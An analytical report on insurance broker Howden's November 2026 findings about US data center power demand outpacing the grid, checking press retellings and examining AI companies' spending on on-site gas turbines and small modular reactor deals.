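# Howden's November 2026 report on AI companies buying gas turbines and small modular reactors

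## What Howden reported and how the press retold it

Data centers house computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Those that train and run AI systems use unusually large amounts of electricity. A single rack of servers can draw as much power as 80 to 100 homes, according to the data company S&P Global, and some new campuses need as much as an entire city. Power cuts are also a serious problem, because a long training run is hard to pause and resume. In the United States, developers can often build such a campus faster than a utility can connect it, and many now plan to generate their own electricity.

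In November 2026, several news outlets covered research by Howden, an insurance broker, which found that power to US data centers has grown about ten times as fast as the US grid since 2000. Some of the coverage also claimed that AI companies were "funneling millions" into gas turbines and small nuclear reactors, and that the AI boom might stop by 2030. Those two claims are much harder to trace to Howden than the growth figures.

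### The terms

Self-supply, which the industry also calls "bring your own power", means that a data center gets its electricity from plants built for it instead of from the public grid. The industry measures it in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and the largest planned AI campuses need one or more. Gigawatts measure how fast a site draws electricity at a given moment, and multiplying that rate by hours gives the amount it uses.

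Before a large site can draw power from the grid, the utility has to study how the new load will affect the system, approve it, and often build lines and substations. The Dutch bank Rabobank estimates that this process, called grid connection, takes 36 to 84 months in the US, while building the data center itself takes 12 to 24 months. According to S&P Global, a developer with a good site can wait, move to a worse site with quicker access, or generate power behind the meter, meaning on the customer's side of the utility meter, where it feeds the site directly.

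Some behind-the-meter plants provide bridge power, which means their owners plan to run them only until the grid connection is ready. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) uses "island mode" for a site that runs entirely on its own generation, whether or not it later joins the grid.

The headlines are about gas turbines and small modular reactors. A gas turbine burns natural gas to spin a generator. Small turbines derived from jet engines can be delivered sooner, but the large ones in power stations use less fuel per unit of electricity. A small modular reactor (SMR) is a nuclear reactor of up to about 300 MW that its makers intend to assemble largely from factory-made parts. A one-gigawatt campus would need four of the largest SMRs, not counting spares for maintenance.

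### What Howden sells

An insurance broker works out with a client what could go wrong, finds insurers willing to cover it, negotiates the terms, and earns a commission or fee on what it places. The insurers carry the risk, not the broker. Howden says it is one of the ten largest brokers in the world and the third-biggest source of business for the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

Howden is pursuing data centers as clients. *Data centre insurance*, its web brochure for prospective clients, advertises policy limits of up to $5 billion and cover for risks including construction damage, cyberattack, lost rent and pollution liability. Howden's brokers also oversee 275 GW of power generation and storage worldwide. Because Howden sells to both data centers and power plants, a data center operator that builds a power plant becomes a customer for both kinds of policy.

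Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Offer a Potential $10 Billion Windfall for Insurers* (2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings analysts put data center premiums at up to $10 billion in 2026, about twice the global market for aviation insurance. Brown & Brown, a broker that competes with Howden, has warned that the insurance market for behind-the-meter sites is less mature and more fragmented than the one for ordinary data centers, according to Captive International's *Data centres create complex challenge with hybrid risks*.

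Howden's commercial interest doesn't make its numbers wrong. Outsiders can check growth in power demand and grid capacity, in some cases easily. The interest is more likely to show in the points a broker chooses to stress, namely that private power plants bring new risks and that existing policies leave gaps.

### Which report this is

The trade magazine Insurance Business published its article on the power findings on 12 November and tagged it "Howden data center supercycle report". Howden had already published a study with nearly the same name. The magazine covered that study on 15 September in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026), which gave the study's title as *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*.

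The September coverage was about catastrophes. Howden had mapped working US data centers against federal severe-weather records and found that 20 locations accounted for around 80% of the data center floor space that severe tornadoes and hailstorms had hit in ten years. Data centers in those places bring in roughly $16 billion a year. Another finding concerned war, after Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March. On the same day, Willard (2026) covered the natural-disaster findings for Artemis, a news site about catastrophe bonds, in *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*.

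The September story touched on power indirectly. Stuart Adam, who heads Howden's US natural resources practice and spoke to the press about the study, said that developers often choose these stormy sites because they offer power and space. Adam has led broking strategy for power companies such as NextEra Energy and Dominion Energy.

The November figures therefore probably come from the same study or a follow-up to it, though the tag is the only direct link between the two. If this is right, Howden's "November report" is November coverage of a report about two months old. For the power findings, there are only press accounts, not Howden's own text.

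### The findings

The fullest account is *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), published in Fortune on 22 November. It gives all but the last of these figures. The last comes from the Insurance Business article *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold* (Lisay, 2026).

- Since 2000, power to data centers has risen by an average of 19% a year, and US grid capacity by 2% a year.
- In 2025 data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity.
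- To hold that share through 2030 at current growth rates, data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power from off the grid, roughly 110 GW. Howden itself considers this unlikely.
- Power constraints are adding up to 72 months to the time it takes to build a data center.

Arshad links to Insurance Business for the Howden analysis, not to Howden, so agreement between the two articles does not independently confirm what Howden reported.

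"Ten times" is 19 divided by 2, rounded up. As a rough check, running the two growth rates backwards from a 5% share in 2025 gives data centers a share of about 1.7% in 2018. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government lab, put the 2018 share at 1.9%. The match is weak evidence because the lab counted electricity used and Howden counted capacity, but it suggests the growth rates are roughly right for recent years.

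The 58% figure takes more unpacking. Suppose the grid had 1,000 units of capacity in 2025 and data centers took 50 of them, and let each grow at its long-run rate:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid capacity, growing 2% a year | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,104 |
| Data center power, growing 19% a year | 50 | 59.5 | 119 |
| Data centers as a share of the grid | 5% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Data centers would need 119 units by 2030. If they can take only 5% of the grid, they get 55, and the other 64, or 54% of the total, must come from elsewhere. Howden's figure of 58% is a little higher, which would fit data center growth of about 21% a year. That is plausible, since Arshad writes of "current growth rates" and recent growth may well be above the 25-year average.

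Nearly all of the 110 GW comes from assuming that data centers stay at 5% of the grid, but no physical limit keeps them there. In the table, their share rises to 10.8% by 2030 if they own no power plants. Berkeley Lab projects that they could use as much as 12% of US electricity by 2028. The 110 GW is therefore an estimate of how much private power would be needed to stop data centers from crowding other users of the grid, not a forecast of what operators will build.

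The 110 GW figure also implies a very large industry. If it is 58% of the total, data centers would need about 190 GW in 2030. S&P Global (2025) published a forecast of 134.4 GW for that year, though it excludes most of the data centers that ordinary companies run for themselves. The forecast came from its research unit 451 Research, whose data Howden used in the September study. S&P Global also reports a projection that behind-the-meter plants will meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030. Howden's own doubts about the 110 GW figure seem justified.

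The 72 months are an upper limit but could easily be misread as typical. Rabobank's ranges show one way to arrive at that number. Subtracting the quickest build, 12 months, from the longest wait for a grid connection, 84 months, gives 72. With the shortest wait and the slowest build, the delay is only 12 months. Howden may have reached its figure quite differently, but the spread shows how much the delay depends on the site. Kathryn Burke of Marsh, another insurance broker, told Fortune that she expects around 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines their developers are counting on. That is also a broker's expectation, but it gives some idea of how common delays are.

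### Three retellings

Lisay and Arshad both describe the tenfold gap as a gap in growth. TechRadar, a consumer technology site, covered the story on the same day as Insurance Business. The summary at the top of its article, *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, instead describes demand as currently outstripping supply by ten times.

In the table, the grid has 1,020 units in 2026 and data centers need 59.5, so supply is about 17 times demand, not a tenth of it, even though demand is growing 9.5 times as fast. If "supply" meant only the electricity that reaches data centers, they would be missing nine-tenths of what they need, and nothing in Howden's reported findings points to a shortfall that large. At first, the grid also adds more units per year than data centers do, with 20 against 9.5 between 2025 and 2026.

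The shortage is still real. New capacity must also serve every other customer, and it must reach each campus's location in the year the campus opens. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, described the problem to Fortune as a "mismatch in timing". A grid has thousands of parts that must work together, so adding to it takes years of study. Utilities are also out of practice at building after some 25 years of almost flat demand. A national ratio can neither show nor rule out a shortage caused by queues and locations.

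TechRadar's headline also describes the AI boom coming to "a grinding halt by 2030". The date probably comes from Howden's 5% scenario, which ends in 2030, since that year appears nowhere else in the reported findings. But the scenario does not end in a halt, because data centers that fail to find 110 GW of their own can take a larger share of the grid, or some can open late. TechRadar's summary, unlike its headline, makes the collapse conditional on nobody bringing new power sources online. That condition is close to impossible, because the grid keeps growing by 2% a year in Howden's own figures.

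The source of "funneling millions" is harder to identify. The phrase appears in TechRadar's headline, while the article's summary and opening make the looser claim that AI companies are turning to reactors and gas turbines. According to Lisay's summary, Howden found that the power gap pushes operators toward on-site generation, a finding that doesn't mention money. Arshad discusses the tech companies' move into energy separately from the Howden figures. TechRadar most likely added the claim about money itself or took it from a source other than Howden.

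As a sum, "millions" is not very informative. Rabobank expects the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centers, to spend between $745 billion and $775 billion on capital projects in 2026. Millions of dollars would be a negligible part of that spending and hardly enough to keep a gigawatt campus online.

On the question of who is buying what, the coverage of Howden gives almost nothing to work with:

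- **Howden's findings, as reported:** no company, no power project, no sum spent on turbines or reactors.
- **Insurance Business:** the headline and summary name Howden and nobody else.
- **TechRadar:** the headline, summary and opening name no buyer, no reactor and no turbine order. "Millions" is the only amount.
- **Fortune:** Arshad cites two totals, a Citigroup projection of over $2.8 trillion in AI infrastructure spending by the big technology companies through 2029 and a Brookings estimate of $10.3 trillion in US investment from 2025 to 2032. Both cover the AI buildout as a whole, and neither is Howden's.

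The broader claim that developers are planning their own plants does not depend on Howden's report. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), which the energy research firm BloombergNEF dated 11 November, the day before the first of these articles, draws on separate research and also finds that developers are planning gas-fired plants because grid delays are holding up projects. The research firm Cleanview, whose count Troutman Pepper Locke cite, found 59 dedicated off-grid power projects for US data centers as of June 2026, more than 90% of them announced since the start of 2025. That count includes both plants under construction and proposed ones. BloombergNEF's finding is about gas and does not support the reactor half of TechRadar's headline.

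## The case for on-site gas turbines, and what companies are paying

Electricity from a private gas plant costs at least twice what a utility typically charges a large customer, but AI companies buy it because they can get it sooner. S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) puts the full cost at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy a one-megawatt supply delivers in an hour. That cost includes spare machines and the equipment that lets a site run as its own small grid. It has risen 30% to 50% in two years as equipment and labor have become more expensive.

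A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year. At $165 per MWh, it would pay about $145 million a year for on-site power, compared with $72 million or less on a typical tariff for large customers. The premium is at least $72 million a year, or about $0.7 million per megawatt.

### What waiting costs

Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. On-site power costs about $1.45 million per megawatt a year. A data center that opened a year early by running on its own gas plant would therefore take in roughly seven to eight times what it spent on electricity that year.

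The cost of leaving chips idle supports a similar conclusion. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) estimates that Meta's data center in New Albany, Ohio, has 471 MW of computing equipment and cost $17.8 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. If the site loses its value evenly over five years, a plausible life for AI chips, each megawatt loses $7.6 million in value a year whether or not it is running. That is about five times the cost of powering it with on-site gas.

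Rabobank estimates that a finished data center could wait one to six years for its grid connection. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gaffney that companies have decided to go as fast as possible because they lose potential revenue every day they are offline.

The argument has some gaps. The $10 million to $12 million is revenue rather than profit, and it also has to pay for chips, buildings and staff. A developer that expects a late connection can order its chips later, which loses time but avoids leaving billions of dollars of hardware idle.

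The premium also lasts as long as the power contract, which may be much longer than the wait for the grid. Over ten years it comes to at least $7 million per megawatt. A one-year head start might barely cover that after other costs, while one of three years, worth $30 million to $36 million in revenue, would cover it much more comfortably. Private gas therefore makes most sense where the grid is many years away, or where the operator can return or resell the machines once the connection arrives. According to S&P Global, most analysts expect data centers to move to the grid eventually because it is cheaper and more reliable.

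Arshad notes that some states now require data centers to bring their own power. Developers there may need a private plant even if the grid could serve them quickly.

### How an on-site gas plant works

A branch line carries gas from a main pipeline to the site, where a small station meters and filters it and adjusts its pressure. Turbines need fuel at high pressure, so some sites also need gas compressors. Inside the turbine, spinning blades compress air, burners mix the air with gas and ignite it, and the hot exhaust drives a second set of blades, which turns the first set and an electric generator. Transformers change the generator's voltage to suit the site's lines, and switches let operators disconnect a faulty machine while the others keep running.

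A site without a grid connection also has to balance its own supply and demand. If generation falls behind consumption even briefly, the generators slow down, and protective equipment may disconnect them. AI data centers are hard to balance because thousands of chips can start or pause work at the same moment. COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from the University of Texas at Austin, describes their power demand as concentrated, inflexible and often spiky.

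Batteries handle the fastest changes in demand because they respond in a fraction of a second, while a turbine takes longer. They can also carry some of the load while a spare starts up after a turbine fails. At Meta's New Albany site, Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* estimates that 173 MW of batteries accompany 400 MW of gas generation.

Uneven load may have damaged the gas turbines at the first Memphis data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, summarizes a CNBC film that describes the damage and xAI's return to grid power, with gas and batteries kept as backup. This account is secondhand, but xAI has certainly bought many batteries. xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, lists $191 million of Tesla Megapacks, large battery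 units, in 2024 and $506 million in 2025. Electrek's *SpaceX’s xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks* puts the total since 2024 at roughly $1 billion.

### Choosing a machine

Buyers mostly choose between jet-derived turbines, large power-station turbines and piston engines. The sizes and efficiencies below are typical ones, and individual models vary.

| | Size of one unit | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Main attraction |
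|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-derived turbine | 25 to 60 MW | 35% to 42% | Arrives nearly complete, sometimes on a trailer |
| Large turbine with a steam turbine added | Several hundred MW | About 60% | Uses the least fuel |
| Piston engine | Up to about 20 MW | 40% to 50% | Small units, so spares are cheap |

Much of large gas turbines' advantage in fuel use comes from adding a steam turbine, which runs on steam made with the gas turbine's hot exhaust. This arrangement is called a combined cycle. The steam equipment takes time to build, so a developer in a hurry may leave it out and run the gas turbine alone, which is called a simple cycle.

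Fuel savings rarely justify a long wait for a more efficient plant. At an illustrative gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, a simple-cycle turbine with 40% efficiency burns about $34 of gas per MWh, and a combined-cycle plant with 60% efficiency burns about $23. For a steady 100 MW load, the combined-cycle plant saves about $10 million a year. At Cleanview's rate, a 100 MW data center could bring in more than $1 billion a year, so a delay of a few days could cancel out a year of fuel savings.

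The small turbines cost more per kilowatt than large ones. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, one of the three biggest turbine makers, said its average price per kilowatt rose in the third quarter of 2026 partly because a larger share of its units were jet-derived. Piston engines also tend to cost more per kilowatt than large turbines, and they need frequent maintenance.

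xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, shows how quickly small machines can arrive. The company has used converted jet engines there, eight of them according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. It reportedly added 19 turbines to the site between late March and early May 2026, as Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines* notes. A utility would struggle to complete the studies for a large new connection in that time.

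### Why a 200 MW data center might buy 300 MW of turbines

A turbine spends some of its time broken or under maintenance. Suppose a data center needs 200 MW and buys 50 MW turbines that are each available 95% of the time. Four turbines are enough only when all four are running, which happens about 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). The data center would be short of power for 1,625 hours a year, more than two months in total.

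With five turbines, it can lose any one and still meet its load. The chance that all five are running is 77.4%, and the chance that exactly four are running is 20.4%. Together these cover 97.7% of the year after rounding, leaving about 198 hours. The same method gives the other rows:

| 50 MW turbines | Total capacity | Share of the year with full power | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 MW | 81.5% | 1,625 |
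| 5 | 250 MW | 97.7% | 198 |
| 6 | 300 MW | 99.8% | 20 |
| 7 | 350 MW | 99.98% | 1.7 |

Data center operators often measure uptime in "nines", as COMPASS Research Consortium explains. Three nines, or 99.9%, allows about nine hours of downtime a year. In this example, the owner needs at least seven turbines to meet that target, which is 75% more capacity than the data center uses.

A power shortage doesn't have to shut down the whole site. With five turbines, in about 95% of the hours with a shortage, three are still running and the site lacks only 50 MW. An operator could pause less urgent work. But if the shortage stops a training run, the company can lose much more than an hour of computing. It pays for both the failed run and the repeat, and releases its model later, as Tony Lenoir, an analyst at 451 Research, said in an S&P Global webinar.

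The same amount of spare capacity prevents more shortages when the machines are smaller. If 25 piston engines of 10 MW each, with the same 95% availability, replaced the five 50 MW turbines, total capacity would still be 250 MW. But the expected shortage would fall from 198 hours a year to about 11, because the site would run short only if at least six engines were out at once.

These results assume that machines fail independently. That is somewhat pessimistic about scheduled maintenance, since an operator can avoid servicing two turbines at once. But it is optimistic about shared causes of failure, such as a break in the gas supply, which buying more turbines doesn't help with.

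### Meta's plants and Williams's money

Meta does not own the new gas plants at New Albany. A subsidiary of Williams, a gas pipeline company, builds and runs the 200 MW Socrates South plant, and a Meta affiliate uses the electricity. The plant has no physical connection to the grid. The Ohio Power Siting Board, a state regulator, approved it in 2025, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025). Williams later won approval for a second 200 MW plant, Socrates North. Williams' *Socrates Power Solution Facilities* gives target start dates in the third and fourth quarters of 2026.

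In 2025, POWER Magazine reported an expected cost of $1.6 billion for the pair, or $4,000 per kilowatt. Williams is investing that money. According to MarketBeat's *Williams Companies Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, it pays for gas pipeline infrastructure as well as the power plants, and Williams recovers it through a ten-year, fixed-price power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's electricity.

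Williams told investors it was aiming for a construction cost of about five times the project's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. For a $1.6 billion project, those earnings would be about $320 million a year. If the plants supplied an average of 300 MW and kept the rest as spare capacity, Williams would need to earn about $122 per MWh on top of its running costs. Adding $34 for gas brings the total to $156, before wages and maintenance. The 300 MW average and the gas price are assumptions, but the result is close to S&P Global's $160 to $170.

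Williams has several more of these plants on the way:

- **Apollo**, next to a Meta campus near Bowling Green, Ohio, is a 350 MW simple-cycle plant with a battery that stores 678 MWh. Williams filed an amended application for it in March, according to New Project Media's *Williams to apply for 500 MW gas, 260 MW BESS project*.
- **Socrates the Younger**, also in Ohio, will have 340 MW of generation under a ten-year agreement and should start in the second half of 2028. Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) reports that it raised Williams's total investment in power projects to about $7.3 billion.

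Other investors are now taking on part of the cost. Davis Polk's *Williams $5.34 billion investment in Power Innovation JV from Blackstone* describes a deal in which a group led by Blackstone funds invests $5.34 billion in five Williams projects for 49% of them. Williams keeps 51% and control of operations. If the investors are paying in proportion to their share, the five projects together are worth about $10.9 billion.

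Under this arrangement, Meta pays a power bill instead of a large upfront cost. Even the full $1.6 billion for the two Socrates plants is only about 9% of Epoch AI's estimate of the New Albany data center's cost. But Meta is committed for ten years, so if grid power becomes available in three, it may still be paying for gas.

### SpaceX's own spending

SpaceX is spending its own money. Its AI division, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has a data center in Memphis called Colossus 2, which is powered by a gas plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, and Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, according to Gaffney. That averages about 26 MW per turbine.

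SpaceX's prospectus discloses an April 30 agreement to buy about $2 billion of mobile gas turbines and related equipment. SpaceX had also agreed in the first quarter to buy more turbines through 2029. Gizmodo reports $925 million for the earlier agreement, while The Next Web's total of $2.8 billion for all turbine purchases implies about $800 million. Either way, SpaceX has committed nearly $3 billion to gas turbines, far more than the "millions" in TechRadar's headline.

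Musk also bought APR Energy, which owns a fleet of trailer-mounted gas and diesel turbines with a total capacity of more than 1 GW. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*, traces the purchase to a US Federal Trade Commission document. The $1 billion price is an estimate, and the reported buyer is Musk himself, so the purchase should not count toward SpaceX's disclosed turbine spending. If he paid $1 billion, the price was less than $1,000 per kilowatt, a quarter of the Socrates figure. APR's turbines had the great advantage of being already built, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the Socrates figure includes new machines, pipeline work and a substation.

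SpaceXAI has agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines at Southaven by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company still plans to use gas there, and in March it received a permit for a 41-turbine plant. Musk has since announced two more data centers at the site (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). The temporary turbines, which had no air permits and drew a lawsuit, let Colossus 2 run while the company prepared a more permanent power supply.

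The main sums in Ohio and Mississippi come from quite different places:

| Sum | What it buys | Who puts up the money |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion | Two gas plants for Meta, 400 MW in total | Williams, which recovers it through a ten-year contract |
| $5.34 billion | 49% of five Williams projects, including those two | A Blackstone-led group |
| $2.8 billion to $2.9 billion | Gas turbines and related equipment | SpaceX |
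| About $1 billion | Tesla batteries | SpaceX |
| About $1 billion (estimate) | APR Energy and its turbines | Elon Musk |

Adding up the column would count some of the Williams projects twice.

### Two newer projects in Texas

A project near Midland, Texas, closely fits the case for bridge power. The power company Vistra, the oil producer Diamondback Energy and the developer Helix Digital Infrastructure plan to supply 486 MW to a leading AI lab they have not named. The lab has signed power agreements for the first phase, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026). The partners aim to start supplying power in the fourth quarter of 2027, and a grid connection of up to 800 MW could follow as early as 2029.

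The on-site plant would therefore give the lab a one-to-two-year head start if everything goes to schedule. At Cleanview's rate, 486 MW of data center could earn $4.9 billion to $5.8 billion a year. The partners have not published what the lab will pay for power, so outsiders can't tell how much of those earnings would go toward the premium.

Proctor (2026) covered an equipment agreement within days of that announcement, in *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*. The agreement is probably for the same campus, since the state and capacity match. ERock, a Houston company, supplies gas-fired piston engines. If the first engines are running by the end of 2027, the lab will have waited about a year from the announcement.

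SpaceX is considering fuel cells instead of turbines. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) reports that the company has applied for an air permit for 4 GW of them at Starbase, its base in South Texas. The cells, made by Bloom Energy, produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They would power a planned $24 billion data center. At the roughly $38 million per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Meta's site, $24 billion would pay for only about 0.6 GW of data center, so the sum may cover just a first phase or leave out most of the chips. A permit application also commits SpaceX to very little, so the 4 GW is only what it might build.

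### The wait for turbines

GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said on October 28 that the company's gas orders in 2026 would cost about 50% more per kilowatt than those in 2025. In the third quarter, the company sold delivery slots for 2032. Ehsan also reports that GE Vernova shipped 5 GW of gas equipment that quarter and signed orders and slot reservations for 11 GW. A reservation is a deposit that holds a place on the production line.

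By then the company had 122 GW under contract. At 5 GW a quarter, delivering all of it would take about six years, until late 2032. In July the company had 116 GW under contract and was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

Some customers hold delivery slots earlier than 2032, and waits differ between manufacturers and models. Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, reported waits of three years or more at Siemens Energy in August, after it booked 15 GW of orders in a single quarter. The big makers are also adding capacity. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, describes expansions at GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, and the return of the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia to the US market.

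Still, the queue for turbines considerably weakens the case for private gas plants. A company that reserves a large turbine today for delivery in 2032 will wait five or six years before it can install it. Rabobank puts the wait for a grid connection at three to seven years, so that buyer might get power no sooner from a private plant, which would cost at least twice as much to run. S&P Global's cost estimate dates from June, and plants with turbines ordered at this year's higher prices may well cost more.

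The speed argument is now strongest for companies that already have a place in the queue or do not need a large new turbine. This would explain why Musk bought an existing fleet, why the Midland partners appear to have chosen piston engines, and why SpaceX is looking at fuel cells.

Utilities need the same equipment to expand the grid. About 80% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are traditional buyers such as utilities, and 20% are buying for data centers. When a data center developer takes an early delivery slot, a utility may have to accept a later one. That could lengthen the grid delays that led the developer to seek a turbine.

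## The case for small modular reactors, and what has been committed

A large gas turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2032, so AI companies have reason to look for other sources of steady power. Google, Amazon and Meta have signed deals with developers of small modular reactors (SMRs). The earliest of these reactors are due in 2030, and most would feed the public grid instead of a data center. As of November 2026, no SMR operated commercially in the United States (Udinmwen, 2026, *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*).

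### What supporters expect

A reactor can run around the clock for months, which suits a data center, and it emits no carbon dioxide while running. Amazon has pledged to reach net-zero carbon by 2040, which gas plants make harder. Data center developers also want predictable costs and a small footprint, according to the engineering society ASCE (2025). Oklo, one of Meta's suppliers, bought more than 200 acres in Ohio for up to 1.2 GW of reactors, according to ESG Today's *Meta Unveils Series of Major Nuclear Energy Deals*. A solar farm producing as much energy per year would cover more than 20,000 acres.

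Like gas turbines and engines, small reactors also limit how much power a plant loses when one unit breaks down. A plant with 12 reactors keeps 92% of its output if one fails.

The argument about cost rests on repetition. Builders have assembled large US reactors mostly on site, and few plants have been close copies of the last. SMR developers want to make the same modules in a factory many times over, so that workers get faster and make fewer mistakes. Economists describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time total production doubles. If the first unit costs C₁ and the learning rate is r, unit number n costs:

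C₁ × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

Amazon and the developer X-energy hope to build 5 GW of 80 MW reactors. That is about 63 units, or almost six doublings of the number built, starting from the first. The last reactor would cost 53% as much as the first at a learning rate of 10%, and 26% as much at a rate of 20%.

Small reactors start with a cost disadvantage. A vessel that holds twice as much does not need twice as much steel, and a small plant needs a control room just as a large one does. A common engineering rule of thumb is that a plant's cost rises with its size to the power of 0.6. By that rule, an 80 MW reactor costs nearly three times as much per kilowatt as an 1,100 MW one. Closing the gap would take about 26 units at a learning rate of 20%, but about 1,000 at 10%. The rule probably overstates SMRs' costs, because their designs are often simpler and their units can share buildings and staff.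 Still, the number of units needed depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody can measure until a developer has built several units.

### The designs

In a nuclear power plant, uranium atoms split and give off heat, a coolant carries the heat out of the core, and the heat makes steam that spins a turbine. The large reactors that US utilities run use water under high pressure as the coolant, and most produce around 1,000 MW. Some SMRs are smaller water reactors, but Google, Amazon and Meta have backed designs with other coolants:

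| Design | Backer | Output of one unit | Coolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Power's Hermes 2 | Google | 50 MW | Molten fluoride salt |
| X-energy's Xe-100 | Amazon | 80 MW | Helium gas |
| Oklo's Aurora | Meta | 75 MW | Liquid sodium |
| TerraPower's Natrium | Meta | 345 MW | Liquid sodium |

Molten salt and sodium stay liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so the reactor vessel can have thinner walls. The Natrium reactor is slightly above the usual 300 MW limit for an SMR. It stores heat, which lets it raise its output for a few hours. Eight Natrium units with a combined normal output of 2.8 GW could reach about 4 GW, according to POWER Magazine.

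The Xe-100's fuel consists of more than 200,000 graphite pebbles that move through the core, each containing roughly 18,000 specks of uranium, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). Layers of carbon and silicon carbide around each speck hold in the radioactive products at high temperatures. Because the pebbles circulate, operators can replace spent ones without shutting the reactor down.

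All four designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Today's large reactors use fuel with under 5%, while HALEU has between 5% and 20%. More uranium-235 lets a small core produce more energy between refuelings, but few plants worldwide can make HALEU.

### The deals

Google's project is the furthest along. Kairos broke ground on Hermes 2 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in April 2026 and expects power from it in 2030. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, has agreed to buy the electricity. Corio (2025) explains in *Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power* that Google will buy the plant's "clean energy attributes" through TVA. These attributes let Google count the carbon-free power toward its own use. Google and Kairos hope to reach a total of 500 MW by 2035. Guerrero (2026),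 in *Breaking ground on a new approach to construction*, describes the power purchase agreement as covering all 500 MW, but Google's announcement applies it only to the 50 MW from Hermes 2.

Amazon bought a stake in X-energy in 2024 as part of a financing round of about $500 million. Their first project is Cascade, near Richland, Washington, where the public power agency Energy Northwest plans four reactors and might later add eight more. Amazon is funding early development and has the right to buy power from the first four. Energy Northwest has not announced a decision to build. In November X-energy hired the engineering company Fluor to work on the reactor buildings and their supporting systems, according to World Nuclear News' *X-energy selects Fluor for second Xe-100 project* (2026).

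In October, X-energy (2026) announced that it and the utility American Electric Power would study a 12-reactor plant in Indiana, with Amazon paying some of the development costs as the project reaches milestones. Udinmwen's article describes the broader 5 GW plan as a purchase deal, but according to Voltgrid News, X-energy's quarterly filing describes the 5 GW as a target for 2039.

Meta (2026) advertised up to 6.6 GW of nuclear projects in January. About 2.6 GW of that comes from large reactors that Vistra already runs, including 433 MW from upgrades. The other 4 GW would come from new reactors. World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* lists up to 1.2 GW from Oklo, 690 MW from two TerraPower units, and rights to 2.1 GW from six more. Meta is also paying Oklo in advance, mainly to help it buy fuel, according to Energy Connects' *Meta Signs Multi-Gigawatt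 Nuclear Deals for AI Data Centers*.

| Project | Capacity | Earliest power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos, Tennessee | 50 MW | 2030 | Ground broken in April 2026 |
| Amazon and X-energy, Washington | 320 MW, perhaps 960 MW | No date announced | No permit application by November 30 |
| Amazon and X-energy, Indiana | 960 MW | No date announced | Feasibility work |
| Meta and Oklo, Ohio | Up to 1,200 MW | 2030, with the rest by 2034 | Land bought; design not yet approved in January |
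| Meta and TerraPower | 690 MW, with rights to 2,100 MW more | 2032 | First Natrium plant, in Wyoming, has a construction permit |

Tech companies have also agreed to buy power from large reactors that their owners are restarting, such as the one at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft, but those are not SMRs.

### Where the electricity would go

None of the projects with a known site is self-supply. Hermes 2 will feed TVA's grid, X-energy describes both of its Amazon projects as grid-scale plants, and Oklo's Ohio reactors will supply the market run by PJM, the largest US grid operator. Meta and TerraPower had not chosen a site when they announced their deal.

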